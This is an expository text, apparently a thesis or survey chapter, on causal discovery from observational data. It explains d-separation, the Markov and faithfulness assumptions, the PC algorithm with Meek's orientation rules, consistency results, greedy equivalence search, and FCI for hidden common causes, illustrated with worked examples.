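# Causal discovery from observational data: what it guarantees in the large-sample limit, and what happens when its assumptions fail

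## Causal graphs, conditional independence and the assumptions that link them

Causal discovery is the branch of statistics and machine learning that studies how to infer from data which variables cause which. Experiments are the usual way to answer such questions, but many are unethical or impractical. Researchers cannot ethically make people poor at random to see whether poverty causes crime, and a biologist studying tens of thousands of genes cannot practically switch each one on and off in turn. Observational data, which are collected without intervening, are much easier to obtain. Since about 1990, researchers have had algorithms that derive causal claims from such data by checking which variables are statistically independent of each other. Under certain assumptions, and with unlimited data, those claims are provably true.

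If X and Y are correlated, X may cause Y, Y may cause X, or something else may cause both, as a drop in air pressure causes both a falling barometer and a storm. Knowing only whether two variables are independent is not enough to distinguish these explanations, and a larger sample only measures the same correlation more precisely. Scheines, in *An Introduction to Causal Inference*, grants this but calls it a fallacy to conclude that probabilities can never carry information about causal structure. With a third variable, patterns of independence can rule out some causal explanations.

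The philosopher Hans Reichenbach had an early version of the idea. His common cause principle, published posthumously in 1956, is that when two events are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause that accounts for the correlation. Around 1990, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and his colleague Thomas Verma, and the Carnegie Mellon philosophers Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines in *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, developed this into a general theory of graphs and probabilities, along with algorithms based on it.

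A common cause "accounts for" a correlation if the correlated events are independent once the state of the cause is known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) illustrates this with a numerical version of Reichenbach's own example, in which the leading man and leading lady of a travelling theatre troupe tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. The food is bad with probability 0.1, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 if it is bad and 0.1 if it is not. Each actor is therefore ill with probability 0.17. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill together with probability 0.17 × 0.17, or about 0.029, but the actual probability is 0.073. On nights with bad food, both are ill with probability 0.64, which is 0.8 × 0.8. On other nights, the probability is 0.01, which is 0.1 × 0.1. Once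 the state of the food is known, one actor's illness gives no further information about the other's.

X and Y are conditionally independent given Z when P(X, Y | Z) = P(X | Z) · P(Y | Z) for every value of Z. Conditioning on Z means looking only at cases where Z has a particular value.

### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph, or DAG (directed acyclic graph), has one point for each variable and an arrow from X to Y whenever X is a direct cause of Y relative to the other variables in the graph. For example, striking a match is a direct cause of the flame if the graph contains only those two events, but if the graph also includes the heating of the sulphur on the match tip, striking causes the flame only through that heating. "Acyclic" means that no sequence of arrows leads from a variable back to itself, so these graphs leave out feedback.

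A causal graph need not include every cause of its variables. A graph in which smoking causes both yellow fingers and lung cancer can omit asbestos, which affects only cancer. It cannot omit a gene that causes both smoking and cancer, because it would then misrepresent how its variables are related. Missing arrows are also causal claims, so this graph, which has no arrow from yellow fingers to lung cancer, implies that yellow fingers do not cause cancer.

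The arrows in a causal graph describe what happens when somebody intervenes. To intervene on X is to set its value from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it and leaving every other mechanism alone. Pearl writes this as do(X = x). In the graph, the intervention removes all the arrows into X and keeps the rest. A randomised trial attempts this by letting a coin flip, rather than the patient's income, education and health, decide who gets the drug. Real interventions can affect more than their target. Scheines imagines a drug that is meant to impair athletic performance, to test whether performance affects confidence, but that also acts directly on anxiety. Because the drug changes both variables at once, we learn little from it about how one affects the other.

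Observing a variable and intervening on it can give very different probabilities for an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of Cheryl, who occasionally has a potassium deficiency (K) that she cannot feel. The deficiency makes her likely to eat a banana (B) and likely to get a migraine (M), but bananas have no effect on migraines, so the graph is B ← K → M. The deficiency has probability 0.2, and the banana and the migraine each have probability 0.9 with it and 0.1 without it. The chance of a migraine is therefore about 0.65 on days when she eats a banana and about 0.12 on other days. Someone who had only these two numbers might well advise her to avoid bananas, but doing so would not prevent her migraines.

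The joint probability of the three variables is a product with one factor for each variable given its direct causes:

P(K, B, M) = P(K) · P(B | K) · P(M | K)

To compute the effect of do(B = 1), we cut the arrow from K to B, which means deleting the factor P(B | K) and setting B = 1 in the remaining factors. The distribution of K doesn't change, so the probability of a migraine is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The probability is also 0.26 under do(B = 0), so eating the banana doesn't affect her risk of a migraine.

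The task determines which of these probabilities matters. Spirtes (2010), in *Introduction to Causal Inference*, supposes that moderate wine drinkers have fewer heart attacks only because some socio-economic factor leads people both to drink wine and to live healthily. An insurer can still use wine drinking to set premiums, because that requires only the probabilities. An epidemiologist would be wrong to recommend wine on the same evidence, because predicting the effect of drinking it also requires the graph.

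### Chains, forks, colliders and d-separation

So a known graph can be used to predict the effects of interventions. Causal discovery instead infers the graph from data, which requires knowing what patterns a graph produces in observational data. Three arrangements of three variables account for nearly all of these patterns.

In a chain, X → Y → Z, the outer variables are normally dependent, and conditioning on the middle one makes them independent. For example, exposure to chickenpox leads to infection, and infection leads to a rash. Among infected children, the rash doesn't depend on where they were exposed. In a fork, X ← Y → Z, conditioning on Y also makes X and Z independent, but they are normally dependent because Y causes both. Smoking causes both yellow fingers and lung cancer, so the two are correlated in the population as a whole, but not among people who smoke the same amount.

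A collider, X → Y ← Z, behaves the opposite way. X and Z are independent, but conditioning on Y can make them dependent. Suppose two coins each land heads 70% of the time, and a bell rings when they match. The coins are independent, so the second lands heads with probability 0.7 whatever the first does. But among the tosses on which the bell rang, the coins always match, so selecting on their common effect has made them perfectly dependent. Pearl's everyday example is a car that does not start. A flat battery and an empty tank are independent, but once the car has failed to start, learning that the battery is healthy makes an empty tank more likely.

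d-separation is the rule that extends this to graphs of any size. Spirtes and his co-authors suggest thinking of each path between two variables as a pipe, where a path is any route along the arrows, whichever way they point, that visits no variable twice. Each variable along the pipe is a valve. Non-colliders start open and colliders start shut. Conditioning on a variable flips its valve, and information gets through only if every valve on the path is open. One complication is that conditioning on an effect of a collider also opens the collider. A neighbour's complaint about the noise is evidence that the bell rang, so it too makes the coins dependent.

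Put exactly, a set of variables S d-separates X from Y when every path between them contains either

- a non-collider that is in S, or
- a collider such that neither it nor any of its direct or indirect effects is in S.

Spirtes and colleagues work through a graph in which two paths connect X and Y. The short path is X → U ← Y, and the long one is X ← W ← Z → V ← Y. With nothing conditioned on, U blocks the short path and V blocks the long one, so X and Y are d-separated. Conditioning on U opens the short path, and conditioning on V alone opens the long one. Conditioning on both V and Z blocks the long path again, because Z is a non-collider on it, while U still blocks the short one. Adding a variable to an analysis may therefore remove a spurious dependence or create one, and we can't tell which without the graph.

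### The assumptions that connect graphs with data

Nothing so far guarantees that real causes leave these traces. That takes an assumption, the *causal Markov condition*: every independence that the causal graph entails by d-separation holds in the distribution. An equivalent version is closer to Reichenbach. Given its direct causes, each variable is independent of all the others except its own effects. (Geiger, Pearl and Verma proved that d-separation picks out all and only the independences that follow from this version.)

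One argument for the Markov condition is Pearl and Verma's theorem that it holds if each variable is a function of its direct causes and its own noise term, and the noise terms are independent of one another. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, say that the condition holds by construction once one has committed to describing the data this way. This is right, but the commitment itself then needs justifying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that expecting causally unrelated noise terms to be independent already assumes something very like the common cause principle. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines argue more from practice. A researcher who randomises a treatment, finds that it is associated with recovery and concludes that it works has relied on the Markov condition, since without it the association might have no causal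 explanation.

The causal Markov condition can fail. Measurements on two entangled particles are correlated even when the particles are too far apart for one to influence the other, and conditioning on no local common cause makes them independent. More ordinarily, the condition fails because of crude measurement. If a common cause varies continuously but the data record only "high" or "low", conditioning on the recorded value will usually leave some of the correlation between its effects.

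The Markov condition entails independences but never dependences, so it cannot show on its own that an arrow is missing. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables entails no independences and is therefore compatible with any data. Discovery also needs an assumption in the opposite direction. *Faithfulness* is the assumption that the causal graph entails every conditional independence in the distribution, so that none is due to a coincidence of parameter values.

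Faithfulness fails if the coins are fair. The bell then rings half the time when the first coin shows heads, and half the time when it shows tails. The same is true of the second coin, so each coin on its own is independent of the bell, even though the two together determine whether it rings. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (Marx, Gretton and Mooij, 2020) analyses a noisy version of this example. In that version, even a researcher who notices that the three variables are jointly dependent cannot tell which is the effect, because their distribution is symmetric in all three. This is why the coins in the earlier example had to be biased. Faithfulness also fails when a cause affects a variable in two ways that exactly cancel, as could happen with birth control pills, which promote thrombosis directly but also prevent it by preventing pregnancy.

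Faithfulness is a risky assumption, but it rules out many candidate graphs. Suppose the only independence among three variables X, Y and Z is the unconditional one between X and Z. The Markov condition alone allows seven causal graphs: the collider X → Y ← Z, and the six ways of joining every pair of variables without creating a cycle. (Scheines gives nine, which is the count if the two cyclic triangles are included.) In the six triangles, the independence would have to be a coincidence, so adding faithfulness leaves only the collider. Scheines defends the assumption by arguing that every science prefers to explain a regularity by structure rather than by luck, though he concedes that "nature might indeed be capricious".

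That inference also assumed *causal sufficiency*, which requires that every common cause of two measured variables is itself measured. This fails, for example, when intelligence affects four test scores and the data contain only the scores. The scores may be independent given intelligence, but an algorithm cannot condition on an unmeasured variable, and it will find no independence among the scores alone. If it assumed sufficiency, it would conclude that every pair of scores has a direct causal link. Hidden common causes also affect what can be inferred from a collider. The same single independence between X and Z could arise if one hidden variable causes X and Y and another causes Y and Z, in which case neither X nor Z need cause Y.

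Sufficiency is an assumption about which variables were measured, unlike the Markov condition, which is about how causation and probability are related in the world. The two are easy to confuse because both involve common causes. Sufficiency is the least popular of these assumptions, and Scheines himself writes that it "rarely seems reasonable".

### What independences can and cannot tell apart

Under all three assumptions, the original puzzle has a partial answer. Suppose X and Y are directly linked, as are Y and Z, but X and Z are not.

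| Graph | X and Z, nothing conditioned on | X and Z given Y |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | dependent | independent |
| X ← Y ← Z | dependent | independent |
| X ← Y → Z | dependent | independent |
| X → Y ← Z | independent | dependent |

The two chains and the fork imply the same independences, so no amount of observational data can separate them by independences alone. Of the four structures, only the collider makes X and Z independent, but dependent given Y. Finding this pattern therefore shows that X and Z are both causes of Y, without an experiment. Common effects thus have a distinctive pattern of independences, while common causes, in which Reichenbach wanted to ground the direction of causation, do not.

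A *Markov equivalence class* is a set of causal graphs that entail the same conditional independences. Verma and Pearl showed that two graphs belong to the same class exactly when they link the same pairs of variables, ignoring direction, and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not directly linked. In an example from Spirtes, A → B ← C ← D and A → B ← C → D are in the same class because they link the same pairs and both have a collider only at B. The two graphs are interchangeable for predicting one variable from another, but they differ on the effects of interventions, since intervening on D changes C only in the first graph. Picking one graph from the class would mean guessing the effect of that intervention, so discovery algorithms aim to return the whole class.

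### Unlimited data, soundness and completeness

The discussion so far takes the independences as given. In practice, a researcher must test for them using a finite sample, and the tests sometimes err. Much of the theory sets this problem aside by assuming an *independence oracle*, a hypothetical source that correctly answers every question of the form "are X and Y independent given S?" Scheines describes the same idealisation: "in effect the population lies before us". In the chapters that follow, the large-sample limit means having this oracle, which represents what a researcher would know with unlimited data.

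Unlimited data here means unlimited independent draws from one stable distribution, and a long record does not always provide them. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen over the centuries, so high values of one go with high values of the other. But each year's value is close to the previous year's, so the yearly values are not independent draws. Their frequencies do not estimate a fixed probability, and an oracle would not report the apparent correlation.

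An algorithm with access to an oracle is *sound* if every causal claim it makes is true when its assumptions hold. It is *complete* if it reports every causal feature shared by all the graphs compatible with the independences. An algorithm that makes no causal claims is trivially sound. Even a complete algorithm may leave part of the graph undetermined. For example, if the data come from the chain X → Y → Z, a sound and complete algorithm must report that X and Z have no direct link and that Y is not their common effect. It must leave the directions of the other two links open because they differ among the compatible graphs.

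Soundness also guarantees a correct result only when the algorithm's assumptions hold. For the two fair coins and the bell, a provably sound algorithm with a perfect oracle may well report that the coins have nothing to do with the ringing. The proof of soundness still holds, because it covers only faithful distributions and this one is unfaithful.

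## The case for discovery when every common cause is measured

With an independence oracle, causal discovery becomes the logical problem of finding which causal graphs fit all of the oracle's answers. The problem is easiest when the data include every common cause of the measured variables. Spirtes, Glymour, Scheines, Pearl and their colleagues fully solved this case in the 1990s. The best-known form of their solution is the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour.

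There are 543 causal graphs on four variables and more than 4 × 10¹⁸ on ten, so checking every graph against the answers quickly becomes infeasible. A researcher who already knows the order in which the variables occur can instead test whether each pair is independent given everything else that precedes the later variable, and draw an arrow if it is not. Spirtes and colleagues credit this method to Wermuth and Lauritzen, and grant that "in a sense" it solves the problem. But researchers often don't know the order, and the method conditions on very large sets of variables. With 37 variables that take three values each, a test that conditions on 35 of them has to consider 3³⁵ combinations of values, or about 5 × 10¹⁶, and even a huge sample will contain almost none of them. PC doesn't need to know the order, and it conditions on sets that are as small as it can make them.

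### The PC algorithm

PC relies on a theorem of Verma and Pearl. Under the Markov condition, faithfulness and causal sufficiency, two variables have a direct link exactly when no set of the other variables makes them independent. A set that does make them independent is a *separating set*. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw an undirected edge between every pair of variables.
2. For each edge, look for a separating set. Try the empty set first, then single variables, then pairs, and so on, using only variables that still share an edge with one of the two ends. On finding a separating set, remove the edge and record the set. Stop when no variable has enough neighbours left to make a set of the next size.
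3. Wherever X – Y – Z remains and X and Z share no edge, look up the separating set recorded for X and Z. If Y is not in it, Y is a collider, so orient the edges as X → Y ← Z.
4. Orient any further edges whose direction now follows, using rules that Christopher Meek worked out and that are set out below.

Suppose a flat battery (X1) and an empty tank (X2) can each stop a car from starting (X3), and a driver whose car doesn't start is often late for work (X4). Other things can also stop the car or delay the driver, so no variable is an exact function of the others. The true graph is X1 → X3 ← X2 with X3 → X4. PC begins with all six possible edges and, if it takes the pairs in numerical order, gets these answers from the oracle:

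| Conditioning on | Independent | Dependent |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | X1 and X2 | X1 and X3; X1 and X4; X2 and X3; X2 and X4; X3 and X4 |
| one variable | X1 and X4 given X3; X2 and X4 given X3 | X1 and X3 given X2, and given X4; X2 and X3 given X1, and given X4; X3 and X4 given X1, and given X2 |
| two variables | none | X1 and X3 given X2 and X4; X2 and X3 given X1 and X4; X3 and X4 given X1 and X2 |

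That makes 17 questions out of a possible 24. The three "independent" answers remove three edges. The battery and the tank are independent without conditioning on anything, so their separating set is empty. The battery and the driver's lateness are independent once we know whether the car started, so the separating set for X1 and X4 is {X3}. The separating set for X2 and X4 is also {X3}, for the same reason. The edges X1 – X3, X2 – X3 and X3 – X4 remain, and without directions they form the *skeleton* of the graph.

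PC uses the separating sets to orient the edges. X3 lies between X1 and X2 but is not in their separating set, so it is a collider (X1 → X3 ← X2). X3 is in the separating set for X1 and X4, so it is not a collider between them, and the last edge must be X3 → X4. If it were X4 → X3, then X1 and X4 would both point into X3, and conditioning on X3 would make them dependent, but they are independent given X3.

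Independence tests on X3 and X4 alone could not show whether breakdowns cause lateness or the reverse. The evidence for the direction comes from how a third variable, the battery, is related to both. Of the 543 causal graphs on four variables, only the true one fits the results of the independence tests. Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019) use a graph of the same shape to introduce PC in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*.

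They also contrast PC with a common way of drawing networks from data, which links two variables whenever they are dependent given *all* the others. In the car example, that method would link the battery to the tank because it conditions on their common effect. PC avoids this mistake by searching for any set of variables that separates the two.

### A chain, where PC orients nothing

In a chain of p variables, X1 → X2 → … → Xp, PC again finds the skeleton, since any variable between two others separates them. But every middle variable is in the separating set for its two neighbours, so there are no colliders. The remaining rules need at least one arrow to start from, so PC leaves every edge undirected.

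The oracle's answers do still rule out most graphs. There are 2ᵖ⁻¹ ways of directing the edges, and the ones that fit are those without a collider. In such a graph, once an arrow points right, every arrow further to the right must point right as well, and similarly on the left. So there is one variable, the root, from which all the arrows point away. Choosing the root fixes the graph, and there are p choices. With four variables the class is:

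- X1 → X2 → X3 → X4
- X1 ← X2 → X3 → X4
- X1 ← X2 ← X3 → X4
- X1 ← X2 ← X3 ← X4

Each edge points one way in some of these graphs and the other way in the rest. The graphs also imply very different effects of interventions. Changing X1 affects X4 in the first graph and affects nothing in the other three. For a chain of 100 variables, changing the first variable affects the last in only one of the 100 equivalent graphs.

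If the researcher knows from outside the data that X1 causes X2, perhaps because X1 happened earlier, they can use the argument from the car example to orient every other edge in turn. If the known edge is in the middle, they can orient only the edges on the side it points towards.

### Why the claims are true

Since the proof that PC is sound uses each assumption at a particular point, it also shows what goes wrong when an assumption fails.

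PC removes an edge only after the oracle reports that two variables are independent given some set of other variables. Under faithfulness, this means that the set d-separates them in the causal graph. No set can d-separate two directly linked variables, because the arrow between them is a path with no intermediate variable that could block it. So PC never removes a true edge unless faithfulness fails, as it does for the fair coins and the bell.

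The proof must also show that PC removes every false edge. Suppose X and Y have no direct link. The graph has no cycles, so they can't both be effects of each other, and we can assume that X is not an effect of Y. Then Y's direct causes d-separate the two. Every path that enters Y through an arrowhead passes through one of those causes, and conditioning on that cause blocks the path. Every path that leaves Y through an outgoing arrow must meet a collider before it reaches X, and conditioning on Y's direct causes does not open that collider. The Markov condition turns this d-separation into an independence, which the oracle reports. PC never removes a true edge, so Y's direct causes remain among Y's neighbours, and PC will test them as a separating set unless it has already found another.

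This part of the argument also requires causal sufficiency. Without it, every set that separates two variables may include a hidden variable, in which case PC will keep a false edge between the two. For example, it would keep false edges between test scores that all depend on unmeasured intelligence.

One recorded separating set for X and Z is enough to tell whether Y is a collider between them, because Y is either in all of their separating sets or in none. If Y is a non-collider, the path X – Y – Z stays open unless we condition on Y, so every separating set contains Y. If Y is a collider, conditioning on it opens the path, so no separating set contains it. Sufficiency also lets us read X → Y as "X causes Y". If we allowed hidden common causes, the arrowhead would show only that Y does not cause X.

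The theorem therefore holds, and the dispute is about whether to accept its assumptions. Spirtes and colleagues call them a strong set that often fails in practice, but argue that they are no stronger than what most causal models in medicine and the social sciences already require. A sociologist who publishes a path diagram without hidden common causes has already assumed sufficiency and the Markov condition. If her diagram is right and faithfulness also holds, the dependences in the population determine the diagram's whole skeleton, whatever theory she cites for it. This is a good reply to people who publish such models, but it gives nobody else a reason to believe the assumptions.

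One argument for faithfulness is that effects are unlikely to cancel exactly. Suppose that in a linear model X affects Y directly with strength a, and also through Z with strength b × c. The two effects cancel only if a = −bc. If the three strengths were drawn at random from any smooth distribution, the chance of that would be zero. Spirtes and Zhang (2016), in *Causal discovery and inference*, add that a graph that explains an independence by a missing arrow has fewer free parameters than one that explains it by cancellation. I give more weight to the first argument, but it assumes that nothing in the world favours cancellation, which critics of the method dispute.

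### Why Meek's rules miss nothing

PC as *Causation, Prediction, and Search* presents it was sound, but it could leave an edge undirected when the independences did settle its direction. Meek (1995), in *Causal inference and causal explanation with background knowledge*, closed this gap with three rules:

- **Rule 1.** If A → B – C, and A and C share no edge, orient B → C. The other direction would make B a collider, which step 3 would have found.
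- **Rule 2.** If A → B → C and A – C, orient A → C. The other direction would make a cycle.
- **Rule 3.** If A shares undirected edges with B, C and D, and C → B ← D, and C and D share no edge, orient A → B.

Rule 3 orients edges that the first two rules miss. Suppose A causes B, C and D, while C and D also cause B. PC finds the collider C → B ← D, but the first two rules orient no other edges. If the edge between A and B were B → A, then C → B → A would force C → A to avoid a cycle, and D → A would follow in the same way. A would then be a collider between C and D, which step 3 has already ruled out. So A → B holds in every graph of the class, although the directions of A – C and A – D remain open.

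Each rule is sound because orienting the edge the other way would create a cycle or a new collider. Completeness is harder to prove, because it means that no further rule could orient another edge. Meek proves it by showing that, for every edge the rules leave undirected, the class contains graphs with the arrow pointing in each direction.

The proof first sets aside the arrows already found, leaving groups of variables joined by undirected edges. Meek shows that if a variable has an arrow into one end of an undirected edge, it also has an arrow into the other end. An outside variable with an arrow into one member of a group therefore has an arrow into every member. Directing the edges inside a group thus cannot create a cycle or a new collider with anything outside it, so each group can be handled separately.

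Inside a group, every loop of four or more variables has a short cut, meaning an edge between two variables that are not next to each other on the loop. If a square had no short cut, then however we directed its edges without making a cycle, some variable would come last and both of its neighbours would point into it. Those neighbours share no edge, so the variable would be a collider that step 3 would have found. This property lets Meek arrange the group's clusters of fully connected variables in a tree, pick one cluster as the root, and direct the edges away from it. He can reverse any edge without creating a collider by moving the root or reordering the variables within a cluster. In the plain chain, the only choice is which of the p variables is the root.

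The rules produce a *CPDAG* (completed partially directed acyclic graph), which some papers call an essential graph. It has the same skeleton as every graph in the Markov equivalence class. An edge has an arrowhead if it points the same way in every graph in the class, and otherwise it is undirected.

Even with completeness, more than one graph may remain. The car example leaves one graph, the chain leaves p, and a graph that links every pair of variables leaves p!, one for each ordering of the variables. The undirected edges in a CPDAG also can't be directed independently of each other. Directing each edge of the chain by coin toss will usually create a collider, which puts the resulting graph outside the class.

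Spirtes and colleagues criticise LISREL and EQS, two widely used programs for fitting causal models, for choosing arbitrarily among equally good models and returning only one instead of the whole class. Spirtes and Zhang point out that for linear models with Gaussian noise, and for unrestricted models of discrete variables, nothing else in the distribution distinguishes the graphs in a class, so no better method could tell them apart. Other kinds of distribution can carry more information about causal direction, but using it requires further assumptions about how effects depend on their causes.

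### From the oracle to data

In practice, statistical tests have to replace the oracle. For linear Gaussian data the usual choice is a test of the partial correlation r, the correlation left between X and Y after removing the linear influence of the variables in S. With n observations, and |S| variables in S, the test computes

z = ½ · √(n − |S| − 3) · ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

If X and Y are independent given S, z roughly follows a standard normal distribution, however large the sample. If they are dependent, z moves away from zero in proportion to √n. When S contains one variable, a partial correlation of 0.1 gives a z of about 1 with 100 observations and about 10 with 10,000.

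PC treats X and Y as dependent when z is far enough from zero. The usual cut-off of 1.96 will not give the right graph in the limit, because the test will still reject one true independence in twenty even with unlimited data. The cut-off has to rise with the sample size n, but more slowly than √n. Then the chances of rejecting a true independence and of missing a true dependence both go to zero, and the test is *consistent*.

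With consistent tests, PC is *pointwise consistent*. For each distribution P that the assumptions allow, the chance that PC returns the wrong CPDAG goes to zero as the sample grows. That is, for every ε > 0 there is a sample size N(P, ε), which may depend on P, beyond which the chance of error is below ε.

With four variables there are 24 possible tests, and PC is right if all of them are right. The chance that at least one is wrong is no more than the sum of their separate chances of error. If each test is wrong one time in a thousand, PC is wrong at most 2.4% of the time, and its chance of error goes to zero as theirs do.

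Pointwise consistency is a weak guarantee because the required sample size N depends on the distribution P, which the researcher is trying to learn about. If the battery has only a slight effect on whether the car starts, N may be enormous, and she cannot tell from the theorem whether her sample is large enough. Glymour and colleagues state that pointwise consistency provides neither error probabilities at a given sample size nor confidence intervals for the graph. Uniform consistency, where one sample size would work for all allowed distributions, requires stronger assumptions.

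We also cannot take consistent tests for granted outside the Gaussian case. When the variables conditioned on are continuous, a dependent distribution can have independent ones arbitrarily close to it, in the sense of closeness that matters for testing. Boeken, Forré and Mooij (2026), in *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?*, show that consistent tests exist for two broad classes of model: conditional exponential families that meet certain regularity conditions, and models whose conditional densities are bounded and cannot change too abruptly. Within these classes, PC is consistent on a set of models that is open (a small enough change to a model in the set leaves it in the set) and dense (every model outside the set has models from the set arbitrarily close to it). This extends the case for PC well beyond the linear and discrete models of the 1990s, though the result is still pointwise.

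PC can also handle very many variables if each has few neighbours. Kalisch and Bühlmann (2008), in *Estimating high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with the PC-algorithm*, prove consistency for Gaussian data even when the number of variables grows as fast as any fixed power of the sample size. Their proof requires an assumption stronger than faithfulness. *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning* (2012) explains that such results depend on the fact that PC, when it makes no errors, never conditions on more variables than the best-connected variable has neighbours.

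On a finite sample, a single test error can cause several errors in the graph. Suppose a test in the car example wrongly finds the battery, X1, independent of X3. PC removes the edge between them. Without that edge, it cannot identify the collider at X3, so it cannot orient X2 – X3 or X3 – X4. Its output is an isolated X1 and the undirected chain X2 – X3 – X4. The opposite error does less damage here. If a test wrongly finds X1 and X4 dependent given X3, PC's output includes a false arrow X1 → X4 but is otherwise correct.

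*Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data* (2008) notes that, on real samples, test errors can lead PC to find conflicting colliders or return a CPDAG that no causal graph fits. In *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026) write that the assumption of correct test results is arguably PC's most fragile in practice, but also the one analysts can do most about, by choosing a suitable test and collecting more data.

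### Reaching the same class with a score

A different approach scores each candidate graph on how well it fits the data, with a penalty for complexity. *Greedy equivalence search* (GES), which David Chickering analysed in 2002, starts with no edges and moves from one Markov equivalence class to another. It keeps adding the edge that raises the score most until no addition helps, then removes edges in the same way. The usual score is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rises with the probability of the data under the graph and falls with the number of free parameters.

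Surprisingly, this short-sighted search finds the right answer when data is unlimited. *Extremely Greedy Equivalence Search* (2025) restates the argument as theorems about the two phases. The first phase can stop only at a class whose independences all hold in the distribution, because if one failed, adding an edge would improve the fit by more than the penalty. This class may have too many edges. In the second phase, removing an unnecessary edge saves parameters without worsening the fit, so the score rises, and the search can stop only at the true class.

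GES's guarantee, like PC's, requires faithfulness and the absence of hidden common causes. According to *Less Greedy Equivalence Search* (2025), BIC meets the conditions on the score for linear Gaussian and multinomial models, among others. BIC gives all the graphs in an equivalence class the same score, so GES also leaves edges undirected. This shows that PC's undirected edges are not due to a weakness in how it searches. The two methods can disagree on finite samples.

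### How many tests are needed

PC's savings depend on the graph. If no variable has more than k neighbours, Spirtes and colleagues bound the number of tests by

p(p − 1) · [C(p−1, 0) + C(p−1, 1) + … + C(p−1, k)]

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from m. For 100 variables with at most three neighbours each, this comes to about 1.6 billion, and they expect the usual number to be far smaller. Testing every pair given every possible set would take about 10³³.

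One well-connected variable can make PC impractically slow. If an effect has 50 independent causes, PC confirms each of the 50 edges only after trying all 2⁴⁹ sets of the other causes. Until recently, it was unclear whether any algorithm could do better without further assumptions.

Franquesa Monés, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery*, largely settled the question. They found that the key quantity is s, the size of the largest group of variables in the CPDAG that all share undirected edges with one another. Their algorithm, Greedy Ancestral Search, needs at most p^O(s) tests, meaning p raised to some fixed multiple of s. The previous best bound had the largest number of neighbours in place of s. In the example with 50 causes, every edge has a direction, so s is 1 and the number of tests grows only as a fixed power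 of p.

The improvement comes from the time-order shortcut. PC finds the whole skeleton before it orients any edges, whereas Greedy Ancestral Search infers which variables cause which as it goes and uses that partial order to choose what to condition on. With the full order, one test per pair of variables would be enough.

Franquesa Monés and colleagues also prove that no method based on independence tests can do much better. A group of s variables has 2ˢ − s − 1 subsets that leave out at least two of its members, and each is a possible conditioning set for a pair it leaves out. If an algorithm never uses one of these subsets, they can construct a different equivalence class that agrees with every test the algorithm ran. So any algorithm needs at least 1,013 tests to be sure of the class when s = 10, and more than a million when s = 20. The graphs that require the most tests are thus those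 with large groups of undirected edges, where the tests also provide the least information about direction.

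## The case for discovery when common causes may be hidden

PC's guarantee holds only if the data include every common cause of the measured variables, and researchers can seldom be sure that they do. Suppose the driver in the earlier example of the car that doesn't start now records whether the radio is dead (X1), whether the tank is empty (X2), whether the car fails to start (X3) and whether she is late for work (X4), but never checks the battery. A flat battery (L) silences the radio and keeps the car from starting. The true graph is X1 ← L → X3 ← X2 with X3 → X4, and L is hidden.

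The four recorded variables have the same independences as in the original example, where X1 was the battery itself. The radio is independent of the tank. Once we know whether the car started, the radio is also independent of the driver's lateness, because X3 blocks the path X1 ← L → X3 → X4. PC therefore gets the same answers from the oracle and returns the same graph, including the arrow X1 → X3. That arrow is now wrong, because repairing the radio would not make the car start. More data would not expose the mistake, since PC's graph fits every independence.

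PC's other arrow, X3 → X4, is still correct. The FCI algorithm (Fast Causal Inference), which Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines developed alongside PC, separates the claims that need causal sufficiency from those that don't. Its output here is

X1 o→ X3 ←o X2, with X3 → X4

A circle at an end of an edge means that the independences do not determine the mark there. X1 o→ X3 means only that breakdowns do not make the radio fail, and it leaves open whether the radio affects the car. FCI still reports that breakdowns make the driver late, even though it allows for any number of hidden common causes.

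### Why the breakdown must be a cause

Claassen and Heskes (2011), in *A Logical Characterization of Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, show that conclusions of this kind follow from simple principles. Two of them are enough for the car, if we assume for now that the sample is not a biased selection:

- If X and Y are independent given Z, but not without it, then Z causes X or Y. To block a path, Z must have an arrow leading out of it along that path, and following the arrows leads eventually to X or Y.
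- If X and Y are independent, but conditioning on Z makes them dependent, then Z causes neither. Z must be a collider or an effect of one, and if it also caused X, say, then Y and X would already have been dependent through it.

Conditioning on X3 makes the radio and the lateness independent, so X3 causes one of them. Conditioning on X3 also makes the radio and the tank dependent, so X3 does not cause the radio and must therefore cause the lateness.

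This four-variable pattern, with two arrowheads into a variable and one arrow out of it, is called a Y-structure. No pattern of independences among three variables is enough for FCI to infer that one of them causes another, whereas PC can find a collider among three variables and infer that its neighbours cause it. Dropping the sufficiency assumption therefore loses a good deal of information, but not all of it.

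### Ancestral graphs

FCI can't list all the causal graphs that fit the oracle's answers. Spirtes, Meek and Richardson (1995) point out in *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias* that infinitely many graphs fit if the number of hidden variables is unlimited. They also describe a pattern of independences that no causal graph on the measured variables alone can explain.

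Suppose two colleagues drive to work on the same road, and nobody records the traffic. Let A be the failure of one colleague's alarm clock and B that colleague's lateness, and let D and C be the other colleague's alarm failure and lateness. B and C are dependent because of the traffic, but A is independent of C and D, and D is independent of A and B. Since A and C are independent without conditioning on B, B is a collider between them, and the edge between B and C needs an arrowhead at B. By the same argument, it needs one at C. A causal graph cannot have an edge with two arrowheads, so PC's collider step produces a contradiction. Spirtes, Meek and Richardson show that, without selection bias, B and C have a hidden common cause in every graph that fits this pattern, and neither causes the other. Observational data can therefore sometimes show that a common cause was not measured.

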